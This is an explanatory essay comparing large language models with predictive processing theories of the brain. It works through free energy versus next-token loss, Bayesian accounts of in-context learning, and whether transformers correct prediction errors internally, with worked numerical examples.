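# Are Large Language Models Predictive Processing Systems?

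## What do predictive processing and language modelling each claim?

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy which hold that brains perceive, learn and act by predicting their sensory input and reducing the error of those predictions. A large language model is an artificial neural network that learns, from enormous amounts of text, to predict what text comes next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are built on such models. Because prediction is central to both, researchers have asked whether language models are themselves predictive processing systems. In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) partly agree that they are. They call the training objective of language models "a form of predictive coding", a term from brain theory, but devote most of the paper to what the models lack. Their partial agreement is notable because Rajesh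 Rao co-wrote the 1999 paper that applied predictive coding to the visual cortex.

### Predicting the senses

Different objects can produce the same pattern of light at the eye. For example, a small object nearby and a large one far away may cast identical images. A brain therefore cannot infer the cause directly from the input. *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, Wiese and Metzinger's primer on predictive processing, describes a way around this problem. Working out the effect of a known cause is much easier than working backwards from effect to cause, so a system can guess the cause, predict the input that would result, compare this with the actual input and adjust the guess.

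Wiese and Metzinger illustrate predictive processing with a teacher who finds a rude note on his desk in blue fountain-pen ink. Three students own such pens, each with a different brand of ink. He has student A write out the same message and compares the inks. If they differ, he moves on to student B. The sample is his prediction, the difference in ink is the prediction error, and the culprit is the hidden cause. Wiese and Metzinger admit that the parallel is loose. The teacher has only three suspects, while a visual image has unlimited possible causes, and a mismatch in ink rules out one student but doesn't show which of the others wrote the note.

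To predict in this way, a brain needs a generative model, which is a model of how observations arise that can assign them probabilities or produce them. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, write it as a joint probability P(o, s) over observations o and hidden causes s. This is the product of a prior P(s), the probability of each cause before any observation, and a likelihood P(o|s), the probability of each observation given a cause. Perception goes in the reverse direction, from an observation to a belief about its cause. Finding the exact belief often takes too much computation, so on these theories the brain uses an approximate one.

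In 1999 Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a way for the visual cortex to do this. Their model is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives back the error. An algorithm that passes predictions down and errors up in this way is called predictive coding. Rao and colleagues explain that the errors quickly revise the current estimate of what is in the world, which is inference, and slowly change the strengths of the connections, which is learning. In a language model the training error drives learning, but it is harder to say whether anything inside the model plays the role that errors play in inference.

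Rao and Ballard trained their network on patches of natural photographs. Physiologists had long known of cells in the visual cortex that respond strongly to a short bar but fall quiet when the bar extends past the region the cell covers. The network's error units behaved the same way. Short bars seldom occur alone in natural images, so the higher level predicts long bars well, and only short ones leave an error. Of 32 error units, 28 showed the effect, and all but 5 of these lost it when Rao and Ballard cut the feedback from the higher level. The simulation showed only that the algorithm could produce the effect. Rao and colleagues cite later recordings of prediction and error signals in visual and auditory cortex.

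Some prediction errors are more trustworthy than others, so predictive processing weights each error by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Suppose a walker expects a tree 10 metres ahead, with a variance of 4, but sees it at 16 metres, with a variance of 1. The expectation has a precision of 0.25 and the visual estimate a precision of 1. The visual estimate therefore has 0.8 of the total precision, and her belief moves by 0.8 of the 6-metre error, to 14.8 metres. In fog, the variance of the visual estimate might rise to 16. Its share of the precision would then drop to 0.2, and the same error would move her belief only to 11.2 metres. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind much of the field's mathematics, gives the same account in *Waves of prediction* (2019), where precise errors are amplified and prior expectations dominate in noisy or dark conditions. The philosopher Andy Clark,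 in *The many faces of precision* (2013), compares the weighting to turning up the gain on chosen error units, and uses it to explain planning and imagination as well as perception.

A system can also reduce prediction error by changing its input instead of its beliefs. *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing* gives the example of someone who predicts the sight of a cat but gets a prediction error. She can switch to a better prediction (it is the computer screen), or she can act, say by going to find the cat, until what she sees fits her original prediction. In *Embodied Prediction*, Clark even treats the control of movement as a kind of sensory prediction, which the body then makes true.

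Active inference extends predictive processing to action. The theory proposes that an agent also acts to make its input fit its predictions. The agent's goal is a prior preference, which is a distribution over the outcomes it expects to bring about. For example, an animal whose prior preference puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature near 37 degrees will register cold as an error, which it can remove by moving into the sun. The agent chooses between plans by scoring each on its expected free energy, which combines the information the plan should yield with how well its likely outcomes fit the preference. Acting and perceiving then form an action-perception loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change its later inputs and the system learns or adapts from those inputs.

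### One view or four?

Predictive processing has no settled terminology. In *Predictive coding I*, Sprevak (2024) lists predictive coding, predictive processing, free energy minimisation and prediction error minimisation as names for a single view, and finds it unclear exactly what that view claims. The differences between the ideas behind these names matter here because a language model could fit one and not another.

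Surprise and variational free energy help to separate predictive processing from language modelling. Surprise is the negative log probability that a model gives to an observation. In bits, an event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1, and an event with a probability of one eighth has a surprise of 3. Variational free energy is surprise plus the error of an approximate belief about hidden causes. That error is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is never negative, so variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise.

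| Term | What it is | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding | An algorithm: each level of a hierarchy predicts the level below and receives back the error | Any system that runs it, whether tissue or silicon |
| Predictive processing | A family of theories on which brains work by reducing prediction error | Perception, learning and, on most versions, action |
| Active inference | The extension of predictive processing to action | Agents that choose between plans |
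| Free-energy principle | A mathematical claim that systems which persist behave as if they minimised variational free energy | Anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings |

Friston's main distinction is between principles and process theories. Predictive processing and active inference are principles. Predictive coding is a process theory, a proposal about how neurons implement the principles, and it has rivals and a growing number of variants. An experiment that refuted one of those variants would not refute predictive processing. By the same reasoning, a language model could lack Rao and Ballard's circuit and still be a predictive processing system.

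Authors also disagree about how action relates to predictive processing. A topic page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, limits predictive processing to perception and presents active inference as its generalisation. Clark includes action in predictive processing from the start, as do Wiese and Metzinger, whose short definition mentions "predictive control". Ramstead and colleagues complain that much of the literature confuses theories of the brain with active inference. For them, active inference concerns how whole organisms select what to do, and perception is one step in that selection.

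The free-energy principle is too broad to help decide whether language models are predictive processing systems. If every system that persists behaves as if it minimised free energy, then fitting that description does not distinguish a language model from a bacterium. Any interesting answer has to come from the narrower claims of predictive processing.

### Predicting text

Language modelling makes no claim about brains. It is an engineering task, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as learning a probability distribution over sequences of text. The units are tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of Germany is", the example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*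 (2026), a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". Multiplying such predictions gives the probability of a whole string:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model is therefore a generative model in the sense defined above, because it assigns probabilities to observations and can produce them, although the formula has no term for hidden causes.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that is the same wherever the token appears. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them using the context. The layers do this mainly through attention. For each token, a layer computes a weighted mixture of information from other tokens (only the earlier ones, in a model that generates text), with larger weights for the more relevant tokens.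 In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" take in information from "class". Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, and these can specialise, for instance in matching verbs to their subjects. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the output of the last layer. Information moves through the stack in one direction, from the first layer to the last.

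Training starts with pretraining, in which the model works through trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. At each position it predicts the next token, and the loss is the surprise of the token that follows. An optimisation algorithm makes small changes to the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, to reduce the loss. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that the loss depends in an almost law-like way on the number of weights, the amount of text and the computing power used. The result of pretraining is a base model, a language model that has had no further training. It continues text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

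In sampling, a program generates text with a base model by picking a token according to the predicted probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again on the longer sequence. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) stresses the gap between sampling and training. Each training step scores a single prediction, but generating a paragraph takes a long chain of predictions. In pretraining, the preceding text comes from the training corpus, whereas in sampling more and more of it comes from the model.

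The language models in the products people use have gone through post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example prompts with good responses, and reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for its own outputs, often based on how people ranked alternative responses. Developers commonly add a penalty for departing from the starting model's distribution, measured by KL divergence, and the combination is called KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The most advanced models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to Millière and Buckner, this lets them solve step-by-step problems that they cannot solve in a single pass through their layers.

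Developers connect models to search engines, databases and programs that run code, and call the combined system an agent. The model outputs a sequence of tokens that the surrounding software treats as a command. The software runs the command and returns the result to the model as more text. Rao and colleagues call these outputs "pseudo-actions", and researchers disagree about whether they count as action in the sense of active inference.

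### Four tests

Both terms in the question "Are large language models predictive processing systems?" are ambiguous. "Language model" may mean a base model, a chatbot after post-training or an agent with tools, and these differ in exactly the respects that matter for active inference. "Predictive processing" may mean an algorithm, a theory of perception or a theory of perception and action together. In *Testable or bust*, Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) define the approach for cognitive systems "either biological or artificial", so under their definition, not being a brain does not rule out a language model. Their definition does require that the system continuously infer the external causes of its sensory inputs, through hierarchical models that send predictions downwards.

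There is also no agreed checklist for predictive processing. Wiese and Metzinger list twelve features and describe the concept as a "semantic cluster" without necessary and sufficient conditions, although they treat seven of the features as necessary for the purposes of the volume their primer introduces. A base model clearly has some of the seven, since it makes statistical estimates and predicts. It has no obvious counterpart to precision-weighted errors or to predictive control, the ability to act so that input fits prediction. A single yes or no would hide these differences, so it is better to split the comparison into four tests.

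1. *Objective.* Does training a language model reduce the same quantity that brains reduce according to predictive processing?
2. *Inference.* When a trained model processes an input, does it reach its beliefs in the way the theory describes, by passing predictions and errors between levels until the errors settle?
3. *Loop.* Is the model part of an action-perception loop?
4. *Preferences.* Does it have anything that works as a prior preference, so that it acts to bring some outcomes about and avoid others?

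The loop and preference tests can give different results for the same weights. When a base model scores a fixed text file, it has no influence on the next line. Inside an agent, its output determines which search results or error messages come back, but its weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so any adaptation has to take place within the text in its context. Post-training introduces reward, so it matters most for the preference test.

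### What a system computes, and how

The objective and inference tests need separating because of a distinction the vision scientist David Marr drew in 1982. His computational level covers what a system computes and why, while his algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to compute it. A third level, implementation, concerns the hardware. Sprevak (2021) explains in *Predictive coding IV* that a physical system implements an algorithm when its physical states and their changes correspond to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and intermediate steps.

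The teacher with the rude note could have a colleague who has marked these students' homework for years and can name the culprit at a glance. Both teachers solve the same problem and can reach the same answer, but only the first works by prediction and comparison. He uses iterative inference, which revises a belief over repeated steps until its errors settle. His colleague uses amortised inference, which goes from observation to belief in one pass, through a mapping she learned during her years of marking.

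Amortised inference, an accepted approach in this literature, learns a direct mapping from sensory input to beliefs about its causes. Ramstead and colleagues mention such schemes, including an early neural network called the Helmholtz machine, and remark that they turn a problem of inference into a problem of learning. A system of this type can reduce the quantity central to predictive processing without running predictive coding. It would then pass the objective test but fail the inference test, at least if the inference test requires correcting errors step by step. A transformer seems at first to perform amortised inference because it sends each input through its layers once, though it might conceivably carry out several rounds of correction across those layers.

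The training objective alone cannot settle whether a language model works by predictive processing. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that language models can do nothing except predict tokens because pretraining rewards token prediction. Among other things, this confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. They aim the warning at sceptics, but it applies equally to enthusiasts, because a model can learn by reducing prediction error without that being any evidence that it works by passing prediction errors internally.

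Psycholinguists have found that people tend to find a word harder to process when a language model gives it a lower probability (a higher "surprisal"). Some take this correlation as support for the theory that comprehension consists largely of prediction. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) questions whether the growing number of such correlations has improved anyone's understanding of what readers compute. It also examines three language models with the logit lens, which extracts a provisional next-word prediction from each layer. The probabilities of likely next words fluctuated sharply from layer to layer, and the patterns differed greatly between the models. If three models with such similar objectives compute their predictions so differently, a match between a model's probabilities and human reading difficulty is weak evidence that the model and human readers use the same algorithm.

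## Is minimising next-token loss the same as minimising free energy?

Next-token loss is surprise, while variational free energy is surprise plus a penalty for an inaccurate belief about hidden causes, so the two are equal only when that penalty is zero. A language model in pretraining can calculate the surprise of each token directly, without an approximate belief. According to predictive processing, a brain can't calculate the surprise of its sensory input this way.

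### Surprise and its upper bound

Over a text of N tokens, the pretraining loss is the average surprise per token:

L = −(1/N) × Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the cross-entropy loss. Natural logarithms give surprise in nats instead of bits, so a token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. On average, L is the entropy of the text (the surprise that even a perfect model could not remove, because text is partly unpredictable) plus the KL divergence of the text's true distribution from the model's. Training can shrink only the divergence. Kenny (2026) notes in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* that minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, which is common in machine learning that makes no use of Bayesian ideas.

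Free energy becomes useful when an observation o has a hidden cause s. To find the exact surprise of o, a system would have to add up its probability under every possible state of the world, which is far too many for a brain. The proposal is that the brain instead keeps an approximate belief q(s) and reduces

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The first term measures how far the belief departs from p(s|o), the exact belief that Bayes' rule would give. The second is the surprise. In this form F is no easier to calculate, because both terms depend on p(o). But Bayes' rule says that p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o), and when this is substituted in, p(o) cancels:

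F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

Here E_q is an average over causes, weighted by the belief q. The first term is the complexity, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The average that follows the minus sign is the accuracy, so free energy is complexity minus accuracy. (Kenny applies the word "accuracy" to the same quantity with its minus sign included, which turns it into a cost.)

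Suppose a text is equally likely to be about sport or cooking. The next word is "score" with probability 0.8 if the topic is sport and 0.2 if it is cooking. Overall, "score" has a probability of 0.5 and therefore a surprise of 0.693 nats. Once the word appears, the exact belief about the topic is 0.8 for sport and 0.2 for cooking. The table compares the free energy of this belief with that of two others.

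| Belief after "score" (sport, cooking) | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| Exact (0.8, 0.2) | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Certain (1, 0) | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 | 0.223 |

The undecided belief doesn't reflect the evidence, and the certain one is stronger than the evidence supports. In this example, both mistakes happen to raise free energy 0.223 nats above its minimum, which is the KL divergence from the exact belief.

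If a next-token predictor gives the correct next token, "score", a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.693. Calculating that loss doesn't require q, a probability distribution over hidden variables such as the topic. A variational autoencoder, by contrast, is a type of neural network that is trained to minimise free energy and has a separate component for producing q.

Language models pass the objective test in a weak sense, because they directly minimise the quantity that free energy bounds. But a table of how often each word follows another, fitted by maximum likelihood, would also pass.

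### What pretraining leaves out

A fully Bayesian learner would also keep a probability distribution over its own weights, with a complexity penalty for moving that distribution away from its prior. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed a practical version that added noise to a network's weights and trained it to reduce the total information needed to describe its errors and its weights. Ordinary pretraining has no explicit penalty of this kind. Developers often penalise large weights, which works like a prior, but training still produces a single best setting of the weights, with no measure of uncertainty around it.

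Rao and colleagues point out that traditional predictive coding also settles on a single most probable estimate of the hidden causes, whereas variational methods aim for a full distribution. If using point estimates disqualified language models as predictive processing systems, it would also disqualify Rao and Ballard's model of the visual cortex.

I think the source of the data matters more. The pretraining corpus is fixed, so a language model can reduce its loss only by changing its predictions. If it gives too low a probability to descriptions of fever, for example, training raises that probability. An organism can also change what it observes. According to Kenny, a language model's predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language, while an organism's depend on its history and on the requirement that its future sensations be typical of a body in a steady state.

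An animal's low probability for fever, by contrast, is part of its prior preference. That probability should stay low even after a week of fever, because an animal that came to expect fever would stop avoiding it. Pretraining has no equivalent, since no text is better or worse for a model trained on it. Kenny argues that a single KL divergence can cover both perception and action, which would make expected free energy unnecessary.

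### Inferring the topic anyway

A belief about hidden causes can help to reduce next-token loss, although the loss doesn't require one. Suppose that in the example above each word depends only on the topic. After one "score", a model that has updated its belief about the topic gives a second "score" a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A model that ignored the first word would still give it 0.5. The updated prediction lowers the average loss on the second word from 0.693 to 0.627 nats. Training therefore rewards a network for doing something equivalent to inferring the topic, even though the topic never appears in the loss.

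*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to explain in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues suggest that a model learns in pretraining to infer what kind of document it is reading, and uses the same ability to work out what the examples in a prompt have in common.

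In their theory, each pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its text unfolds. Concretely, a concept sets the parameters of a hidden Markov model, which is a process that moves between unobserved states and emits tokens as it goes. The prediction for a prompt is then an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

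Each new example multiplies the weight of the concepts that fit it. Under certain conditions, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples until the right concept has nearly all the weight.

Prompts made of examples differ from the ordinary documents a model is trained on. A biography goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but it rarely jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt listing people's nationalities might. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still converges on the best answer, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unusual jumps between examples remove. Longer examples help because more of the prompt then resembles normal text. The theorem assumes a model that fits its pretraining distribution perfectly, so it doesn't establish what real networks do.

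To find out, they generated a synthetic corpus of 1,000 documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens, and trained small networks on it. The networks became more accurate when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. When the corpus contained only one concept, extra examples didn't help. Learning from the prompt also failed when the corpus had random transitions between tokens, and when the prompt used concepts absent from pretraining. A Bayesian learner would fail in the last case too, since evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior probability is zero.

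The same experiments show that two networks with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in how well they infer the task. On a vocabulary of 50 tokens, with 64 examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and an accuracy of 81%. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running state, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's structure may suit data from a hidden Markov model.

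### Beliefs in the residual stream

Good predictions are only indirect evidence that a network tracks hidden causes. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for beliefs about those causes in the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They trained small transformers on data from known hidden Markov models, so they could calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe after any sequence.

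One of these processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. An observer with belief η (a list of probabilities for the three states) who sees token x should update to

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where T(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With the values that Shai and colleagues used, an observer who starts undecided gives the first state a probability of 85% after one A, and 97% after two. If the second token is B instead, the three probabilities become 36%, 59% and 5%. Every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and for Mess3 the points form an intricate fractal.

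The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from these numbers to the ideal beliefs and recovered the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. As a control, they shuffled which belief went with which input and refitted the map. It sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

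For Mess3, similar beliefs give similar next-token predictions, so the network might have represented only the predictions. Shai and colleagues tested this with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. They measured how far apart the network placed these states. The distances closely matched those between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information that was useless for predicting the next token but would matter for later ones.

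Shai and colleagues found the beliefs for this second process only when they joined the activations of all the layers, not in any single layer. This result is compatible with a computation that builds the belief in stages, but a linear map can't show what the stages are. They say they didn't test whether the network performs Bayesian updating.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to real language models. The processes had three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens, so a vector of 64 numbers could easily hold the beliefs. For natural language, the space of possible beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it. Good prediction also doesn't logically require this kind of representation, since a researcher has hand-built a transformer that solves the random-bits task perfectly without representing the beliefs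 linearly.

### Does the order of the evidence matter?

If a Bayesian regards observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, rearranging them doesn't change her conclusions. Order often did affect the networks that Xie and colleagues trained. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In their theory, order has some effect even on an ideal predictor because of the jumps between examples, but the effect on these networks was large.

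Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned a related requirement into a test of real language models. The martingale property says that a forecaster's average future forecast must equal her present one. If she gives rain a 60% chance today, the forecasts she might make tomorrow, each weighted by how likely she is to make it, must also average 60%. For a sequence of observations Z, the property is

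p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k

Suppose a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to generate the other 50. The generated results contain no new information about the drug, so producing them should not shift the model's average prediction. Falck and colleagues call such a shift an "introspective hallucination".

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. In the simplest task, they gave the model 50 tosses of a biased coin and had it generate either 25 or 100 more. They repeated this many times and compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian reference model. On the short continuations, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. On the long ones, they fell outside it more often. All the models except GPT-3.5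 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 failed under other settings of that task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task that described symptoms and diseases in words.

Falck and colleagues also checked whether each model's uncertainty shrank at the right rate as it was given more coin tosses. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate and also did best on the martingale tests with coins. They suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3, in which case base models may approximate Bayesian inference better than instruction-tuned ones.

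Falck and colleagues conclude that they falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They clearly refute the claim that models perform exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but they acknowledge that small errors accumulate over long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

The broad conclusion has a further problem. A language model's next-token probabilities always multiply into a single joint distribution over strings, and the model conditions on the text so far according to that distribution. The tests show that this distribution is sensitive to order where a statistician would want order not to matter. But order usually matters in text, and a run of zeros and ones does not by itself specify that they are independent coin tosses. *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should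 Be Bayes-Consistent* (2026) makes the related point that it is often unclear which Bayesian ideal a pretrained model should match.

### Counting the cost in surprise

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models fail the exact test and ask how much worse this makes the models' predictions, measured by surprise. If the data follow the Bayesian reference's predictions b, a model with predictions q has an average extra loss of exactly KL[b ‖ q] at each step. A model can therefore be sensitive to order and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian.

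Chlon and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model released in 2024, on sequences of random symbols. With two possible symbols, the extra loss after 256 symbols was 0.020 bits per step for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter one. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022. For comparison, a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. These figures slightly understate the raw models' extra loss, because the team mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions to rule out probabilities near zero.

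But after 256 symbols, a simple counter that predicts each symbol at its observed frequency would do about as well as a Bayesian. The two differ when data are scarce. After four symbols from an alphabet of four, the counter gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared, whereas a Bayesian still gives it some. At that length, the smaller Qwen model was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian than to the counter, but still 0.12 bits away from the Bayesian. Chlon and colleagues obtained both numbers by averaging the model's predictions over different orders of the same symbols, which removes the effect in dispute. I take this as good evidence that the model does more than count, and weaker evidence that any single prediction is Bayesian.

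Chlon and colleagues trace the sensitivity to order to positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in a transformer's input. They trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses. Reordering the tosses had no measurable effect on the predictions when the model had no positional encoding and its readout pooled all the positions. It had a small effect when the model used any of four common encodings. A language model can't simply drop positional encoding, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things.

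The reply by Chlon and colleagues barely addresses one of Falck and colleagues' findings. It scores single predictions on data from outside the model, while the coin-toss failures were most common when a model continued at length from its own outputs. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) accepts that Bayesian behaviour is only approximate in long generations, and proposes filtering out the continuations that depart from it. According to *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025), even networks built for Bayesian prediction are imperfect on this test, becoming slightly too confident over the first few generated steps and then stabilising. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the test to written reasoning by measuring whether a model's initial opinion predicts the average change in its opinion. For a Bayesian, the average change would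 be zero whatever the initial opinion.

Chlon and colleagues also went beyond the linear maps of Shai and colleagues by testing whether Qwen uses the information in its activations. To predict a coin's next toss, a Bayesian needs to know only how many tosses there have been and how many came up heads. Chlon and colleagues could recover both numbers almost perfectly from Qwen's activations. They then copied the part of the activations that carried these counts from one prompt into another prompt with different counts. Doing this in one of the later layers moved the prediction 88% of the way to the first prompt's prediction, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The model's prediction therefore depends on a summary of the evidence sufficient to form a Bayesian belief, though the experiment doesn't show how the earlier layers compute that summary.

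## Does a transformer infer by repeatedly correcting its errors?

A transformer probably doesn't infer by repeatedly correcting its errors, at least within a single pass through its layers. Researchers can read provisional predictions out of its middle layers, and these predictions improve with depth. This improvement alone doesn't make the process predictive coding, which requires each revision of a belief to come from a prediction error. Some newer designs run in loops, but a loop can repeat a computation without correcting anything.

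### Settling on a belief

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Predictive Coding*, derive the algorithm from variational free energy. In a hierarchy, inference and learning go as follows:

1. Start with an initial belief at every level.
2. From each level, predict the belief at the level below. The lowest level predicts the sensory input.
3. Subtract each prediction from its target, and multiply the error by its precision.
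4. Adjust every belief to reduce the weighted errors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the beliefs settle.
6. Change the connection weights slightly, using the errors that remain.

Step 4 balances two errors for each belief, one from failing to predict the level below and the other from departing from what the level above predicts. Millidge and colleagues point out that the sensory data themselves never travel up the hierarchy, and that the algorithm has no direct pass from the input to the top level.

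The smallest version has one belief μ, an observation o and a prior with mean m. If the belief directly predicts the observation, and both distributions are bell curves, free energy is (apart from a constant)

F = ½ πₒ (o − μ)² + ½ πₚ (μ − m)²

where πₒ and πₚ are the precisions of the observation and the prior. Each round moves the belief a small step downhill on F:

μ ← μ + κ [πₒ (o − μ) − πₚ (μ − m)]

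Suppose the observation is 2, the prior mean is 0, both precisions are 1, and the step size κ is 0.25. The first step is then 0.25 × (2 − 0) = 0.5, and the second is 0.25 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.25.

| Round | Belief | Distance from observation | Distance from prior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.063 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 0.875 | 1.016 |
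| Settled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each round covers half the remaining distance, and the belief settles at 1. There, the observation pulls the belief up exactly as hard as the prior pulls it down, so the errors stop changing but don't disappear.

The weights change only after this. Suppose the prediction is a weight w times the belief, and w starts at 1. The learning rule multiplies the remaining observation error (1) by the belief (1) and by a learning rate, say 0.1, which raises w to 1.1. A belief of 1 will then predict 1.1, a little closer to the observed 2.

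Larger networks can need many rounds of error correction. In *Hybrid Predictive Coding*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2022) normally ran 100 rounds per image in a four-level network that learned handwritten digits.

### The same answer in one pass

A little algebra gives the settled belief without any rounds:

μ* = m + [πₒ / (πₒ + πₚ)] × (o − m)

This is the precision-weighted update from the example of the walker and the tree, and *Perceptual multistability* (2025) presents it as the basis of predictive coding. Here the update gives 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. A network trained on many cases with these precisions could learn to halve its input. It would return 1 directly, without predicting the observation or calculating an error, and nobody could tell from the answer which method produced it.

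The two methods give different answers when conditions change. If the observation becomes noisier and its precision falls to one third, the correct belief is 0.5. The iterative rule reaches 0.5 once it is given the new precision, but the halving network still returns 1. Tschantz and colleagues write that amortised inference can't take context into account and that it loses accuracy because it uses one mapping for every input, a loss known as the amortisation gap. A transformer largely avoids the first problem because the context is its input.

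People recognise many things within about 150 milliseconds of seeing them, which leaves little time for repeated rounds of prediction and correction. Tschantz and colleagues therefore built a hybrid network in which a single forward sweep supplies a first guess at every level and rounds of predictive coding refine it. The sweep learns to match the beliefs on which the refinement settles. As training went on, the accuracy of the sweep alone approached that of the full network. The network also needed fewer rounds for familiar images than for novel ones.

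So predictive coding can include one-pass inference, and a transformer might resemble the hybrid's forward sweep without its refinement. The hybrid also suggests checking whether a transformer works longer on harder inputs, as a system that corrects errors until they settle should.

### One trip through the layers

A transformer layer makes two additions to the vector h at each position in the text. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

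h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Δ_ℓ(attention) + Δ_ℓ(feed-forward)

The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a large table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A final function turns the scores into probabilities.

Information only moves up the stack, so layer 20 can't send a prediction down to layer 5 and receive an error back. Attention doesn't change this, because layer 20 reads the vectors of earlier tokens as layer 19 output them. The model's final prediction reaches its lower layers only after the surrounding software picks a token and feeds it in as new input.

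A transformer also has no units dedicated to errors. Its layers could learn to subtract predictions, since adding a negative vector is subtraction, but the architecture doesn't require them to. A predictive coding network calculates an error at every level, whereas a transformer's training calculates one loss at the output. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to that loss. Training uses this to change the weights for future texts, but doesn't revise the vectors for the current text.

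In deployment, a transformer computes no prediction error, even at its output. When a chatbot writes "Berlin", the word comes from its own probabilities, so there is no independent next word to compare with the prediction. Each word in a user's prompt could serve as a target for the prediction made just before it, but the model takes the word as its next input without comparing the two.

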